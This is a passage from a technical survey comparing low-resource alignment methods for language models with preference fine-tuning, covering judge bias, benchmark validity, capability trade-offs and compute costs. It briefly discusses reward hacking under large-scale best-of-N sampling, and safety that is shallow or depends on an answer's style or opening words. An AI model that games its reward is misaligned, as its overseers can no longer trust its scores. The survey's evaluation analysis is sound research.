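Over all the features tested, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B changed 288 correct judgments to wrong ones and 243 wrong ones to correct ones, so some of its changes are probably due to inconsistency rather than bias. GPT-3.5-Turbo changed 1,087 correct judgments to wrong ones and only 118 the other way, which is much clearer evidence of bias. A judge's accuracy on the original pairs doesn't show how susceptible it is to bias. Another reward model was as accurate as the Skywork model on those pairs (83.1% against 83.0%) but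 changed correct judgments to wrong ones twice as often.

Newer judges seem less biased towards long answers, though this varies. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) found almost no length bias in 21 judges on MT-Bench, but warns against generalising from one scoring method. *Judging the Judges* (2026) found that three judges preferred padded answers, Claude preferred shorter ones, and GPT-4o was nearly neutral. When the shorter answer was incomplete, all of them usually, and rightly, preferred the longer one.

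Other style effects persist in recent tests. According to *Style Over Substance* (2026), adding one decorative sentence to an answer changed 8–20% of some judges' safety verdicts. *Style Wins, Substance Loses* (2026) reports that judges of research ideas reacted strongly to style and were poor at telling the ideas apart. Presentation affected their marks for clarity most, but also their marks for feasibility.

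### When style outweighs facts and safety

In *Style Outweighs Substance*, Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues (2024) asked judges on Arena-Hard for an overall preference and for separate ratings of style, completeness, correctness, safety and conciseness. Across the tested models, the overall score had an average correlation of 0.999 with style, 0.88 with correctness and 0.73 with safety. These correlations alone don't prove that style decided the result, since a model that writes well may also be more accurate.

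They therefore changed one model's answers and had GPT-4o-mini judge them again. Changing an important fact in every answer lowered the score by 13%, compared with 63% for making the answers much shorter and 96% for making them sarcastic. The comparison is a little unfair, because sarcasm affects a whole answer and a false fact may affect only one sentence. But a user who relies on the false sentence would probably prefer the sarcastic answer.

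Tests with known answers can give very different results from Arena-Hard. Feuer and colleagues compared models before and after DPO, and one trained on the Magpie dataset rose from 18.0 to 40.8 on Arena-Hard. Its world knowledge score fell from 23.6 to 21.8, its safety score rose from 43.9 to 48.9, and its gain in following instructions was within the margin of error. The Arena-Hard gain greatly overstated the model's overall progress and did not reflect its loss of knowledge.

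A judge can also miss real improvement. In the same study, models trained with SFT on more data did better on tests of knowledge, instruction following and safety, but Arena-Hard scores did not follow this pattern.

### When the trainer and the judge are related

A method that learns from one model's preferences may score well when a second model judges it simply because the two models have similar preferences. *Preference Leakage* (2025) measured how much judges favour models trained on data from a related model. The average bias was 19.3% when the model that generated the data descended from the judge, 8.9% when the two belonged to the same series, and 2.8% when they came from different series.

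The reward models used to train and test Weak-to-Strong Decoding's Pilot-3B are related, but this is easy to miss because different developers made them. Song and colleagues used one, ArmoRM, to label the pairs that trained Pilot-3B, and the other, Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2, to score the results on HH-RLHF. *Skywork-Reward* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) reports that ArmoRM labelled 59,539 of the 81,973 pairs in the Skywork training set. Version 0.2 dropped about 5,000 of these, which leaves ArmoRM's labels on about 70% of the data.

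This connection is weaker than it would be if ArmoRM did both jobs. Nearly two-thirds of the pairs ArmoRM labelled were about maths or coding, which Pilot-3B's training data left out. People labelled the 6,709 Skywork pairs that contrast refusing a request with complying, so the harmlessness scores have some independent basis. Best-of-N sampling with ArmoRM gained only 2 to 7 points on HH-RLHF, so following ArmoRM's preferences does not guarantee a high score.

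The arrangement can rule out that the method only exploits errors specific to ArmoRM, but not that both reward models give higher scores to the same layout. The Skywork model was very sensitive to formatting in the tests by Zhou and colleagues. GPT-4 Turbo also ranked Weak-to-Strong Decoding above its rivals on other tests, so a quirk of the reward models is unlikely to explain the whole advantage. But GPT-4 Turbo may also give higher scores to the same style, and Song and colleagues say their results highlight the importance of style in alignment.

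In the sparse steering experiments, the reward models used for training and evaluation are more closely related. Hu and colleagues trained their value models on scores from Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B and evaluated the results with Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B. They describe the evaluator as independent, and the two reward models have different base models, which makes them less likely to share an error specific to one base model. But they belong to the same series, and their error rates in the table above are almost the same. The value models for Llama-3.2 also started from reward models in that series.

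The further check with GPT-4o changes one of the conclusions. On everyday instructions, sparse steering raised Qwen3-1.7B's Skywork score by 3.65 points over the base model, more than twice the instruct version's gain of 1.65. With GPT-4o as the evaluator, the gains were almost equal, at 0.31 for sparse steering and 0.29 for the instruct version on GPT-4o's own scale. On harmful requests, the GPT-4o scores confirmed that sparse steering greatly improved on the base model, and again placed it ahead of the instruct version.

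So the gains don't come only from how Skywork scores answers. But GPT-4o gave each answer a single mark for harmlessness, helpfulness, accuracy, creativity and detail combined. A short refusal can lose marks for lack of detail, and a harmful answer can gain marks for being thorough. We therefore can't tell from the marks whether an improvement came from safer answers or better-written ones.

### Why truthfulness needs two numbers

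A model that answers every question with "I have no comment" never says anything false. TruthfulQA therefore also measures how many answers are informative, meaning that they offer something relevant to the question. The most useful figure is the share of answers that are both truthful and informative. These are some of Song and colleagues' results for Llama-3.1-70B.

| Method | Truthful | Informative | Both |
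|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 48.4% | 97.3% | 45.9% |
| RE-Control | 49.8% | 88.9% | 38.8% |
| URIAL | 86.9% | 88.6% | 76.5% |
| Weak-to-Strong Decoding | 86.1% | 99.4% | 85.4% |

RE-Control, which edits the model's activations, slightly increased the number of truthful answers but reduced the number that were both truthful and informative. URIAL and Weak-to-Strong Decoding gave truthful answers about equally often, but URIAL scored 9 points lower on the combined measure. On truthfulness alone (the first column), RE-Control seems to help and URIAL seems to be the best method.

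Two small language models labeled which answers were truthful and informative, so these figures can contain errors too. But the combined score counts only answers labeled as both, so a method can't score high with answers that say very little. Safety scores need a similar second measure, such as the share of harmless requests that the model refuses.

### Safety that depends on style or on the first words

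A model can pass a safety test written in one style and do worse on a test written in another. Xiao, Tonekaboni and colleagues (2025), in *When Style Breaks Safety*, found that fine-tuning on harmless examples in a particular style weakened a model's safety for requests in the same style. Adding a small amount of safety data in the styles of the training examples prevented this. Small datasets used in low-resource training often have a deliberately uniform style, so a safety test should include requests in that style.

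*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024) reports that safety training often acts mainly on the first few tokens of an answer. This fits the evidence that alignment changes the opening most. Hu and colleagues found that the base model's uncertain positions were mostly near the beginning on harmful requests, but more evenly spread on everyday instructions. A method that supplies only a good opening may therefore look safer than it is if the test checks only whether the answer begins with a refusal.

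Better training can improve safety beyond the opening of an answer. In *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026), changing the order of the training examples made DPO suppress unsafe text 2.7 times as strongly between tokens 20 and 100. A test that scores only the opening would miss much of this improvement.

### What a fair test needs

A fair comparison would score each method separately for quality and alignment. Maths and coding problems with known answers are useful because they don't need a judge. For open-ended answers, the judge should be independent of the training signal, and so should the source of the labels the judge was trained on. *Style Over Substance* also recommends changing the style of the answers without changing their content, scoring them again and reporting how many verdicts change.

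The test should also have several turns, because a method that improves only the first answer would do well on many of the usual tests and still be frustrating to use. The HH-RLHF prompts that Song and colleagues used had only one turn, as do AlpacaEval's. URIAL and LIMA both had trouble after the first turn.

Human checks are necessary too, but people can also prefer answers because they are long or well presented. Asking them specific questions helps, such as whether each claim is correct and whether the answer does what the user asked. The sample also has to be large enough. If two methods are about equally good, the win rate has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points with 100 comparisons and about 3.5 with 800.

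## Comparison with fine-tuning on preference data

Nearly every low-resource method improves on an unmodified base model. Anyone choosing a method also needs to know how it compares with other low-resource methods, and whether training the large model on preference data would give better answers. Few studies directly compare low-resource methods with such training, and most that do use small or old models.

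### Cheap methods on the same base model

Song and colleagues tested Weak-to-Strong Decoding and six other low-resource methods on three large base models. The table shows the results for Llama-3.1-70B. The first two columns show how often a reward model scored the method's answer above a reference answer on HH-RLHF, the next two come from TruthfulQA, and the AlpacaEval 2 scores are length-controlled win rates.

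| Method | Harmless | Helpful | Truthful | Truthful and informative | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct generation | 47.73 | 67.86 | 48.35 | 45.90 | 2.48 | 4.70 | 6.14 |
| ARGS | 30.21 | 45.86 | 62.18 | 49.08 | 3.50 | 0.80 | 2.77 |
| Best-of-N | 53.93 | 76.43 | 68.91 | 65.24 | 5.65 | 5.30 | 6.93 |
| CARDS | 50.91 | 78.86 | 57.41 | 50.06 | 2.29 | 1.60 | 5.18 |
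| RE-Control | 60.27 | 78.14 | 49.82 | 38.80 | 4.01 | 4.20 | 5.98 |
| Aligner | 87.84 | 88.36 | 57.77 | 55.20 | 4.65 | 4.10 | 6.23 |
| URIAL | 81.72 | 86.57 | 86.90 | 76.50 | 9.82 | 8.40 | 5.61 |
| Weak-to-Strong Decoding | 98.49 | 95.71 | 86.05 | 85.43 | 23.65 | 16.20 | 7.57 |

Weak-to-Strong Decoding has the best score in every column except truthfulness, where URIAL scores slightly higher. Its AlpacaEval 2 score is more than twice URIAL's, although much of that lead probably comes from the text its draft model generates.

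The harmlessness scores depend strongly on where the aligned text comes from. ARGS, best-of-N, CARDS and RE-Control can only choose from or adjust what the base model would write, and they score between 30 and 60. The other three methods bring in aligned text from outside, as examples, a rewritten answer or a drafted opening, and they score between 82 and 98. These three also had the highest harmlessness scores on Llama-3-70B and Gemma-2-27B. This pattern would be expected if coverage is the main problem, because when a base model rarely writes a good refusal, the first four methods have few to choose from or adjust.

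Several methods improve some scores but lower others. ARGS raises truthfulness from 48.35% to 62.18%, but its MT-Bench score falls from 6.14 to 2.77. The share of answers that are both truthful and informative rises by only 3 points, so most of the extra truthful answers seem to be uninformative. CARDS gains 11 points for helpfulness on HH-RLHF but drops from 4.7 to 1.6 on Arena-Hard. Aligner nearly doubles the harmlessness score and hardly changes scores on the three chat benchmarks. URIAL improves every score except MT-Bench, which is consistent with its trouble with second turns.

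Apart from Weak-to-Strong Decoding, only best-of-N improved every column. It returns an answer that the base model generated without interference, so it is unlikely to produce broken text. Its gains were small, though, and its Arena-Hard score fell slightly on the other two base models.

The ranking also depends on the base model and the settings. On Gemma-2-27B, CARDS raised the AlpacaEval 2 score from 3.33 to 7.41 and improved all the other reported scores. ARGS did badly on all three models, but its results are sensitive to the weight it gives the reward. Shen and colleagues cut that weight from 1.5 to 0.4 in their tests on larger models because the higher weight made the text incoherent.

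### How trained models score

Song and colleagues' comparison includes no 70-billion-parameter model trained on preference data. But Lambert and colleagues trained Tülu 3 70B from the same Llama-3.1-70B base and also tested Meta's official Instruct version, which allows a rough comparison on AlpacaEval 2.

| Model built on Llama-3.1-70B | Length-controlled win rate |
|---|---|
| Base model, direct generation | 2.5% |
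| Base model with URIAL | 9.8% |
| Base model with Weak-to-Strong Decoding | 23.7% |
| Tülu 3 after SFT | 26.3% |
| Official Instruct version | 33.4% |
| Tülu 3 after SFT and DPO | 49.6% |

Weak-to-Strong Decoding covers about two-thirds of the distance from the base model to the official Instruct version, and URIAL covers about a quarter. The best low-resource method scores close to a model trained with SFT alone, and DPO adds another 23 points to that model's score. The gap between Weak-to-Strong Decoding and the official Instruct version is similar for Llama-3-70B. Weak-to-Strong Decoding reaches 20.1% on that base model, while the Instruct version has 34.4% on the AlpacaEval 2 leaderboard of May 2024, which *Distributional Preference Alignment of LLMs via Optimal Transport* (2024) reproduces.

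Scores from different papers may not be comparable. *AlphaPO* (2025) reports 51.7% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct trained with SimPO on data labelled by the reward model ArmoRM. SimPO is a variant of DPO that does not use the starting model's probabilities. *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (2026) reports 25.9% for SimPO with the same starting model and what appears to be the same data. Most of this difference probably comes from the training settings, since scores for a fixed model vary much less (two other papers report 22.9% and 28.1% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct without further training). The gap of a few points between Weak-to-Strong Decoding and SFT could therefore be due to measurement differences alone, but the 26-point gap between Weak-to-Strong Decoding and Tülu 3 after DPO is harder to explain that way.

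As a second check, Song and colleagues measured an MT-Bench score of 7.06 for Llama-3-70B with Weak-to-Strong Decoding, while Zhao and colleagues measured 8.74 for the official Instruct version. The two teams got close scores for URIAL on this base model (6.04 and 6.40), so their scoring seems similar enough for the gap to be real.

Fine-tuning on preference data doesn't guarantee a high score. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) reports 13.1% on AlpacaEval 2 for Llama-2-70B with DPO, and 23.3% when DPO started from the chat version. Weak-to-Strong Decoding on a newer base model does at least as well as both. The quality of the starting model and the data seems to matter more than the use of DPO.

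Results with ArmoRM also help to explain why best-of-N scores so low. Song and colleagues used ArmoRM to choose among the 70-billion-parameter base model's answers and scored 5.65%. *AlphaPO* reports 47.2% for a model with only 8 billion parameters, trained with DPO on ArmoRM's labels. That model had a large advantage because it was already aligned, but ArmoRM can evidently identify answers that do well on this test, and the base model writes very few of them.

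AlpacaEval 2 may understate the advantage of trained models. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) replaced it with a harder test because many recent models do well on its simple prompts, such as "Who is Larry Page?" On Arena-Hard, which uses more difficult prompts, Weak-to-Strong Decoding scored only 16.2.

### Direct comparisons with DPO

A direct comparison by Shen and colleagues, published in January 2026, is more favourable to low-resource methods. They took LLaMA-7B after SFT and either trained it further with DPO or steered it with one of five token-level or segment-level methods. GPT-4o compared the answers to 300 prompts from HH-RLHF. In the last column, each tie counts as half a win.

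| Method, against DPO | Wins | Ties | Losses | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARGS | 24.5% | 3.4% | 72.1% | 26.2% |
| Transfer Q* | 31.3% | 4.1% | 64.6% | 33.4% |
| CARDS | 38.3% | 6.5% | 55.2% | 41.6% |
| GenARM | 49.6% | 5.3% | 45.1% | 52.3% |
| LLMdoctor | 57.8% | 6.4% | 35.8% | 61.0% |

With 300 prompts, these scores have a margin of error of about 5 percentage points, so LLMdoctor beat this DPO model, GenARM roughly matched it, and the other three clearly lost. This order makes sense because GenARM and LLMdoctor train their guides to score individual tokens, while the other three use ordinary reward models.

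The comparison between LLMdoctor and DPO is about whether to put the preferences into the model itself or into a second model, the guide, that runs beside it. The guide and the DPO model both learned from HH-RLHF's preference data, and in this test the guide was built from the same 7-billion-parameter model that it steered. A win for LLMdoctor therefore does not mean that alignment without preference training works better than alignment with it. The guide adds computation to every token, but the developer can adjust its influence after training. DPO fixes the strength of the change during training, and Shen and colleagues report only one setting of β for it.

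The DPO baseline may also be weak. Shen and colleagues give its learning rate as 5 × 10⁻⁴ for one epoch in one place, but elsewhere they say all baselines used 5 × 10⁻⁶ for three epochs. In *HelpSteer2* (2024), Nvidia's researchers tried several learning rates for DPO on a 70-billion-parameter model and chose 2 × 10⁻⁷. Shen and colleagues used smaller models and LoRA, both of which tolerate higher rates, but 5 × 10⁻⁴ is 2,500 times as high as Nvidia's rate and could well have damaged the model.

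HH-RLHF is an old dataset too, and newer preference data can be much better. HelpSteer2 reports that a reward model trained from Llama 3 70B on HH-RLHF picked the better answer in 73.9% of the tests in RewardBench. The same base model reached 88.8% after training on only about 10,000 newer pairs of answers with detailed human ratings. Better data would probably help LLMdoctor's guide as well, so the choice of dataset affects how well both methods represent current practice more than it affects which one wins.

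Shen and colleagues then used a 7-billion-parameter guide to steer larger Tülu 2 SFT models. At 70 billion parameters, LLMdoctor had a length-controlled win rate of 82.5% on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 82.0% for full DPO training. The two are effectively tied, because the margin of error with 805 prompts is nearly 3 points. Matching DPO is still a good result for a method that never trains the large model.

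However, the baseline in that test was Tülu 2 7B after SFT, a much weaker model than the usual GPT-4 Turbo. *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (2024) reports that Tülu 2 70B with DPO won only 15.7% of the time against GPT-4 Turbo. Tülu 3 70B, a later model in the same series, reached 49.6% after DPO. The 15.7% figure is not corrected for length, but the difference is far too large for that to explain it. Both models were trained with DPO, so most of the progress came from a better base model, better data and more careful SFT.

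Shen and colleagues' results are good evidence that a trained guide can match an ordinary DPO run on the same data. They don't show whether a guide can match a full current post-training pipeline. A guide might also benefit from more and better data, but a small one would have to store what it learned in far fewer weights.

### Familiar and unfamiliar problems

Fine-tuning teaches a model about the problems in its training data, so we might expect it to do better on those and worse elsewhere. Mohsin, Umer and Fox (2026), in *Continuous-Utility Direct Preference Optimization*, tested this with maths problems. Their training method, CU-DPO, works as follows:

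1. The model solves each of 450 problems in eight ways, such as step by step or backwards from the goal.
2. A judging model gives every solution a score from 0 to 1, with partial credit for good reasoning.
3. DPO trains the model to prefer the best approach to the seven others.
4. A second round of DPO compares better and worse solutions that use the same approach.

They compared it with ordinary DPO, which learned only from right-or-wrong labels, and with two methods that don't change the weights, best-of-8 and self-consistency. Self-consistency draws eight solutions and returns the most common final answer. The table shows accuracy for Qwen3 8B. Training used problems from DeepMath and HARDMath2 but not from GSM8K. The coding and causal reasoning results come from separate versions of the training.

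| Method | DeepMath | HARDMath2 | GSM8K | HumanEval | Causal reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One answer, no training | 61.5% | 39.4% | 66.4% | 71.8% | 76.1% |
| Ordinary DPO | 62.7% | 40.6% | 67.5% | 73.5% | 77.8% |
| Best-of-8 | 65.3% | 43.8% | 70.2% | 77.1% | 81.6% |
| Self-consistency, 8 answers | 66.4% | 44.9% | 71.0% | – | – |
| CU-DPO | 67.2% | 45.9% | 68.9% | 77.4% | 80.8% |

Best-of-8 beat ordinary DPO on every task, by 2.6 to 3.8 points. CU-DPO did best on the two familiar maths tests, but both sampling methods did better on GSM8K. Mohsin and colleagues attribute this to the narrow focus of the training, which sampling from the original model avoids. The maths test sets they built have only 150 problems each, so a one-point gap means little by itself, but results were broadly similar with DeepSeek-R1 8B and Gemma-2 9B.

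Training with CU-DPO on 450 problems helped less with unfamiliar kinds of problems than with familiar ones, but the results do not show that it caused much harm. Across seven models, it improved all 21 scores on three familiar tests and 15 of 21 on three unfamiliar tests. The other six scores each fell by less than one point.

These tests measure answer quality, not harmlessness or honesty. They also suit sampling particularly well, because a maths problem has a single correct number and the most common answer from several attempts can be used, which has no equivalent for a request for advice.

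### Newer models and combined methods

Results from 2026 on more recent models are mixed. Sparse steering largely matched post-training on small Qwen3 models but not on Llama 3. In Mohsin and colleagues' Qwen3 experiments, sampling did better than ordinary DPO but worse than an improved form of DPO, at least on familiar maths. None of these direct comparisons includes a large current model.

Developers can also use a low-resource method on an already aligned model. *REAR* (2026) chooses among Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's answers according to how well they fit a user's preferences. The average score over five measures rose by 8.4% with best-of-N and by 11.6% with a tree search, compared with the model's single most likely answer. Choosing among answers this way is useful when preferences differ between users, since retraining the model for each person would be impractical.

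The gain can be very small if the model being aligned is already better than the helper. On the May 2024 AlpacaEval 2 leaderboard, Aligner's 2-billion-parameter rewriter raised Claude 3 Opus's score from 40.5% to 41.8% and Qwen1.5 72B Chat's from 36.6% to 36.7%.

### Abilities lost and gained

Leaving the large model's weights unchanged should protect its other abilities. Weak-to-Strong Decoding did not reduce performance on maths or code, but training its small draft model with DPO did. Full post-training can weaken some abilities, but it also improves many others. The table shows what DPO changed in Tülu 3 70B, with the official Instruct version for comparison. PopQA tests knowledge of lesser-known facts, DROP tests reading comprehension, and MATH contains competition problems.

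| Test | After SFT | After SFT and DPO | Official Instruct version |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 91.1 | 93.5 | 93.7 |
| MATH | 53.7 | 62.3 | 56.4 |
| MMLU | 78.9 | 83.3 | 85.3 |
| HumanEval, ten attempts | 92.9 | 92.4 | 93.6 |
| PopQA | 48.6 | 46.3 | 46.4 |
| DROP | 77.2 | 74.1 | 77.0 |
| Safety | 94.4 | 89.0 | 76.5 |

DPO slightly lowered factual recall (PopQA) and reading comprehension (DROP), and lowered safety by 5 points. The gains on MATH and MMLU were larger than the losses on PopQA and DROP, and the average over all twelve tests rose from 72.6 to 76.2. A low-resource method that leaves the weights unchanged avoids the losses but also misses these gains. With Weak-to-Strong Decoding, Llama-3.1-70B got 82.5% on GSM8K, about 9 points below Tülu 3 after SFT. The base model's prompt had four solved examples and Tülu 3's had eight, but this difference is unlikely to account for the whole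 gap.

The size of the alignment tax depends on the training recipe. At 405 billion parameters, DPO lowered Tülu 3's score on MATH from 63.4 to 59.9, but reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards then raised it to 67.3, higher than before DPO.

Small-scale preference training can make a model worse. *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models* (2026) compares six training methods, including DPO and PPO, on models of 3 to 4 billion parameters. Average scores over eight kinds of question mostly changed by less than 0.3 points. But DPO lowered SmolLM-3B's writing score from 3.80 to 2.90, and ORPO, which combines SFT and preference training in one step, cut Llama-3.2-3B's average from 6.33 to 2.12. A team with little experience of training models could therefore pay for fine-tuning and end up with a worse model, whereas it could switch off a cheap inference-time method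 that gave bad results.

### Variety and resemblance to people

Alignment usually makes a model's answers less varied. In Shen and colleagues' tests on the 7-billion-parameter model, DPO gave the least varied answers of the methods compared, while LLMdoctor had the highest win rate and still gave fairly varied answers. ARGS's answers were also varied, but worse.

Inference-time methods do not automatically preserve diversity. GenARM and Transfer Q* both lost some of it, and LLMdoctor's diversity depended on how Shen and colleagues trained the guide. Removing the part of the training that covers every stretch of an answer lowered diversity from 0.47 to 0.34 and the score against DPO from 61% to 53%. Any method that gets close to π⋆, whether by training or by steering, has to move probability towards high-reward answers.

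Lake and colleagues found that the information missing from aligned answers was usually unhelpful, so less variety does not always hurt the user. Lost variety matters more for tasks such as brainstorming, or for sampling methods that need several different attempts.

Post-training also makes models worse at predicting what people do. For *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) collected nearly 26 million responses from 208,021 participants in psychology experiments and measured how much probability each model gave to the response a person actually chose. In one experiment, people had to decide whether strings such as "bunkpunk" and "seaplane" were real words, and one participant answered that "seaplane" was not. A model that predicts people well has to give some probability to that mistake, even though a good assistant would answer correctly.

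Base models predicted people's choices better than their post-trained versions did in almost every comparison. The average difference was small, at 0.11 standard deviations for instruction training and 0.14 for reasoning training, but it grew from 0.02 for Qwen2 to 0.16 for Qwen3.5, even though the base models kept improving. Higher confidence in the same choices cannot fully explain the difference, because the models' top choice also matched people's choices less often after post-training.

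Binz and colleagues consider this a form of alignment tax. It comes from what developers train for, since fine-tuning a model on data from such experiments made it predict people better than its base model did, even on new tasks. They did not test base models under inference-time alignment. Steering a base model towards correct and helpful answers would probably make it less human-like too, but only while the steering is on. A research group could then use the same weights to run an assistant and to simulate human participants.

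## Total cost of the cheap methods

A low-resource method that gives somewhat worse answers than a fine-tuned model can still be the better choice if it uses far fewer resources in total. That total includes extra computation for every answer, memory for any helper models, one-time preparation, and work that other developers have already done, which is easy to overlook.

### Time per token

Song and colleagues used 20 prompts from AlpacaEval 2 to measure how long each method took to generate a token, as a multiple of the time the base model took alone.

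| Method | Llama-3-70B | Llama-3.1-70B | Gemma-2-27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARGS | 2.25 | 2.11 | 2.82 |
| CARDS | 3.23 | 3.67 | 2.01 |
| Aligner | 1.35 | 1.30 | 1.06 |
| Best-of-N | 0.94 | 1.07 | 1.02 |
| RE-Control | 0.98 | 1.04 | 1.06 |
| URIAL | 0.90 | 1.03 | 1.00 |
| Weak-to-Strong Decoding | 0.84 | 1.03 | 0.99 |

Differences of about 10% are probably noise. URIAL can't really be faster than the base model alone, despite its 0.90 on Llama-3-70B, because it runs the same model on a longer prompt. Weak-to-Strong Decoding could be faster, because a 3-billion-parameter model writes part of the answer.

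ARGS and CARDS are slow because they alternate between generating text and scoring it, and these steps cannot run in parallel. The CARDS paper reports about 70% less decoding time than existing methods, but here CARDS was slower than ARGS on both Llama models. A base model probably writes more segments that fall short of the target score, which CARDS then has to reject and redraw.

Time per token also leaves out the length of the answer. A method with a ratio of 1.03 takes about 1.55 times as long per answer if its answers are 50% longer. Song and colleagues ran everything in a standard research library so that faster serving systems, such as vLLM, would not distort the comparison. They also could not get Weak-to-Strong Decoding to work end to end in vLLM, and a developer who had to give up such a system to use the method could be slowed by much more than 3%.

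### Why best-of-N looks almost free

Best-of-N generates N answers and keeps one, but its measured ratio on Llama-3.1-70B is only 1.07. To generate a token, a GPU has to read all the model's weights from memory, about 140 GB for a 70-billion-parameter model at 16 bits per weight. For a single answer, this reading takes much longer than the arithmetic, so the GPU can work on several answers at once in almost the same time.

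*Fast Best-of-N Decoding via Speculative Rejection* (Sun, Haider and colleagues, 2024) points out that the user's waiting time barely depends on N, but a large N may need several GPUs. The extra answers displace no other work if they use capacity that would otherwise be idle, but on a busy server, the fifteen answers that best-of-16 discards take the place of answers to fifteen other questions.

Memory limits how many answers fit on a GPU. *Sampling-Efficient Test-Time Scaling* (2025) identifies the main bottleneck as the key-value cache, which stores intermediate results for every earlier token so the model doesn't have to recompute them. For Llama-3.1-70B, the cache takes about 0.33 MB per token. Sixteen answers of 2,000 tokens need about 10 GB, and a thousand need about 650 GB.

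Speculative Rejection, the method that Sun and colleagues propose, saves memory by abandoning poor answers early:

1. The model starts many more answers than the GPU could hold if they all reached full length, for example 5,000.
2. When memory is nearly full, a reward model scores the unfinished answers, and the method drops a fixed share with the lowest scores.
3. The model continues the others, and step 2 repeats whenever memory runs low.
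4. The method returns the finished answer with the highest score.

In one example with 1,000 answers, dropping the right ones after 256 tokens would have saved about 85% of the tokens and still kept the best answer. Ordinary best-of-N needed 16 to 32 GPUs to match the reward that Speculative Rejection reached on one GPU in similar time. However, Speculative Rejection also makes it possible to draw thousands of answers with little compute, which increases the risk of reward hacking.

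### Helper models and long prompts

Nudging adds about 15% to the running time when both models cache their earlier computations. Fei and colleagues found that Llama-2-70b generated text at 0.87 times its normal speed with Llama-2-7b-chat guiding it. Running time depends heavily on the implementation. When they called the models remotely without caching, 100 maths problems took 286 seconds with Nudging and 5,330 seconds with proxy tuning, which has to combine three models at every token.

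Sparse steering reduces a similar overhead by steering only some of the tokens. Hu and colleagues estimate that steering every token takes about ten times as much compute as ordinary decoding, because a value model as large as the base model scores ten candidates at each position. Steering a fifth of the tokens requires an average of two value-model passes per token and roughly matched best-of-8, which generates eight full answers.

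The second model also takes up memory. At 16 bits per weight, Pilot-3B adds about 6 GB to the 140 GB of a 70-billion-parameter model, and proxy tuning with two 7-billion-parameter models adds 28 GB. Hu and colleagues found that, for Qwen3-4B, adding sparse steering to best-of-N gave equally good answers with far fewer candidates. This cut sampling time from 85 seconds to 9, but memory use rose from 8.6 GB to 19.7 GB.

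A model that rewrites the user's question delays the start of the answer. Song and colleagues found that this delay was most noticeable when P-Aligner handled few questions at once. They expect the delay to matter less with larger main models, which take longer to answer.

Example prompts need no second model, but they take up part of the context window. URIAL's 1,011 tokens fill about a quarter of Llama 2's 4,096-token window. Some companies also charge separately for storing a processed prompt (caching) and for reusing it. According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, a guide for developers, storing a prompt costs 1.25 times the normal input price for GPT-5.6 and later models, and reusing it costs less than the normal price. If reuse costs less than 75% of that price, caching saves money from the second request. But the guide recommends a cache lifetime of 30 minutes, so a service that gets one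 question an hour could pay the higher price every time.

### When training pays for itself

*Inference-Time Distillation* (2025) gives a simple formula for when a one-time cost pays for itself:

break-even number of tasks = one-time cost / saving per task

In that paper, the one-time cost is collecting demonstrations from a stronger model, but the formula works equally well for alignment training. Suppose one answer takes 2 GPU-seconds (an invented figure). Best-of-16 then takes 32 GPU-seconds, 30 more than a single answer from a trained model, even without counting the reward model. The reinforcement learning stage of Tülu 3 405B took 11,776 GPU-hours, or about 42.4 million GPU-seconds. At 30 GPU-seconds saved per question, the savings would equal the compute used in that stage after about 1.4 million questions.

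The result depends heavily on the assumptions. Each row below the first changes one of them.

| Assumption | Extra GPU-seconds per question | Questions to break even |
|---|---|---|
| Original example | 30 | 1.4 million |
| Each answer takes 10 GPU-seconds | 150 | 283,000 |
| Best-of-4 instead of best-of-16 | 6 | 7.1 million |
| A method that adds 15%, as Nudging does | 0.3 | 141 million |
| The final run is only 9% of the training compute | 30 | 15.7 million |

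The last row applies to a team that develops its own recipe, since experiments and failed runs used more than 91% of Olmo 3's post-training compute.

A service that receives 1,000 questions a day would need almost four years to reach 1.4 million, and its developer would probably have moved to a newer model by then. A service that receives a million questions a day would reach that number in a day and a half.

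The calculation assumes that both options give equally good answers. This favors best-of-N on a base model, which did much worse than trained models on chat tests. The calculation also favors training in another way, because the 11,776 hours exclude SFT and DPO.

### Borrowed supervision

Many cheap methods are cheap because someone else has already done expensive alignment work. For example, Pilot-3B, the small model that drafts openings in Weak-to-Strong Decoding, started as an aligned model from Meta and learned from the answers of two larger models, Google's Gemma-2-27B-it and Nvidia's Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Instruct.

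Nvidia made its model by further training Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, Meta's aligned version of Llama-3.1-70B. Song and colleagues then used Pilot-3B to guide the Llama-3.1-70B base model, so the small model had learned partly from an aligned descendant of the model it was guiding. This is a reasonable way to test the method, but someone who wants a good assistant could download the aligned 70-billion-parameter model instead. The method would be more useful for a new base model that has no aligned version.

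Hu and colleagues' sparse steering also relied on earlier work by people and other models. Its value models were cheap to train, but the training set included about 80,000 answers that a pool of 17 language models gave to UltraFeedback prompts, and about 38,000 examples from a safety dataset. The Skywork reward model scored these answers and examples, and its developers had used people and AI models to curate its preference data. Hu and colleagues left Nudging out of their comparison partly because it was hard to fairly match the cost of post-training its aligned guide with the cost of training a value model.

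Whether to count borrowed work depends on the question. A team choosing a method today can treat a free reward model as requiring only the computation to run it. But the borrowed work has to count when the question is whether low-resource methods could replace expensive alignment altogether, because somebody must keep producing good aligned models and preference data. URIAL and AlignEZ rely on much less borrowed work, because URIAL needs only three good examples and AlignEZ uses the base model's own answers.

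### Access to the model

A cheap method is of no use if the model's owner does not provide the access it needs.

| Access needed to the large model | Methods |
|---|---|
| Text in and out | Example prompts, prompt rewriting, best-of-N with a separate reward model, answer rewriting |
| Token probabilities | In-context DPO, ARGS, CARDS, GenARM, sparse steering, proxy tuning, Nudging, Weak-to-Strong Decoding |
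| Weights or activations | Activation editing, SFT, DPO, LoRA |

All the methods in the second row except in-context DPO also need the model to continue a partial answer that another model may have written or changed. Weak-to-strong search needs this too, but it doesn't need the probabilities. Pan and colleagues similarly conclude that methods that change the input are suited to closed models, while methods that act during generation often need access to the model's internals.

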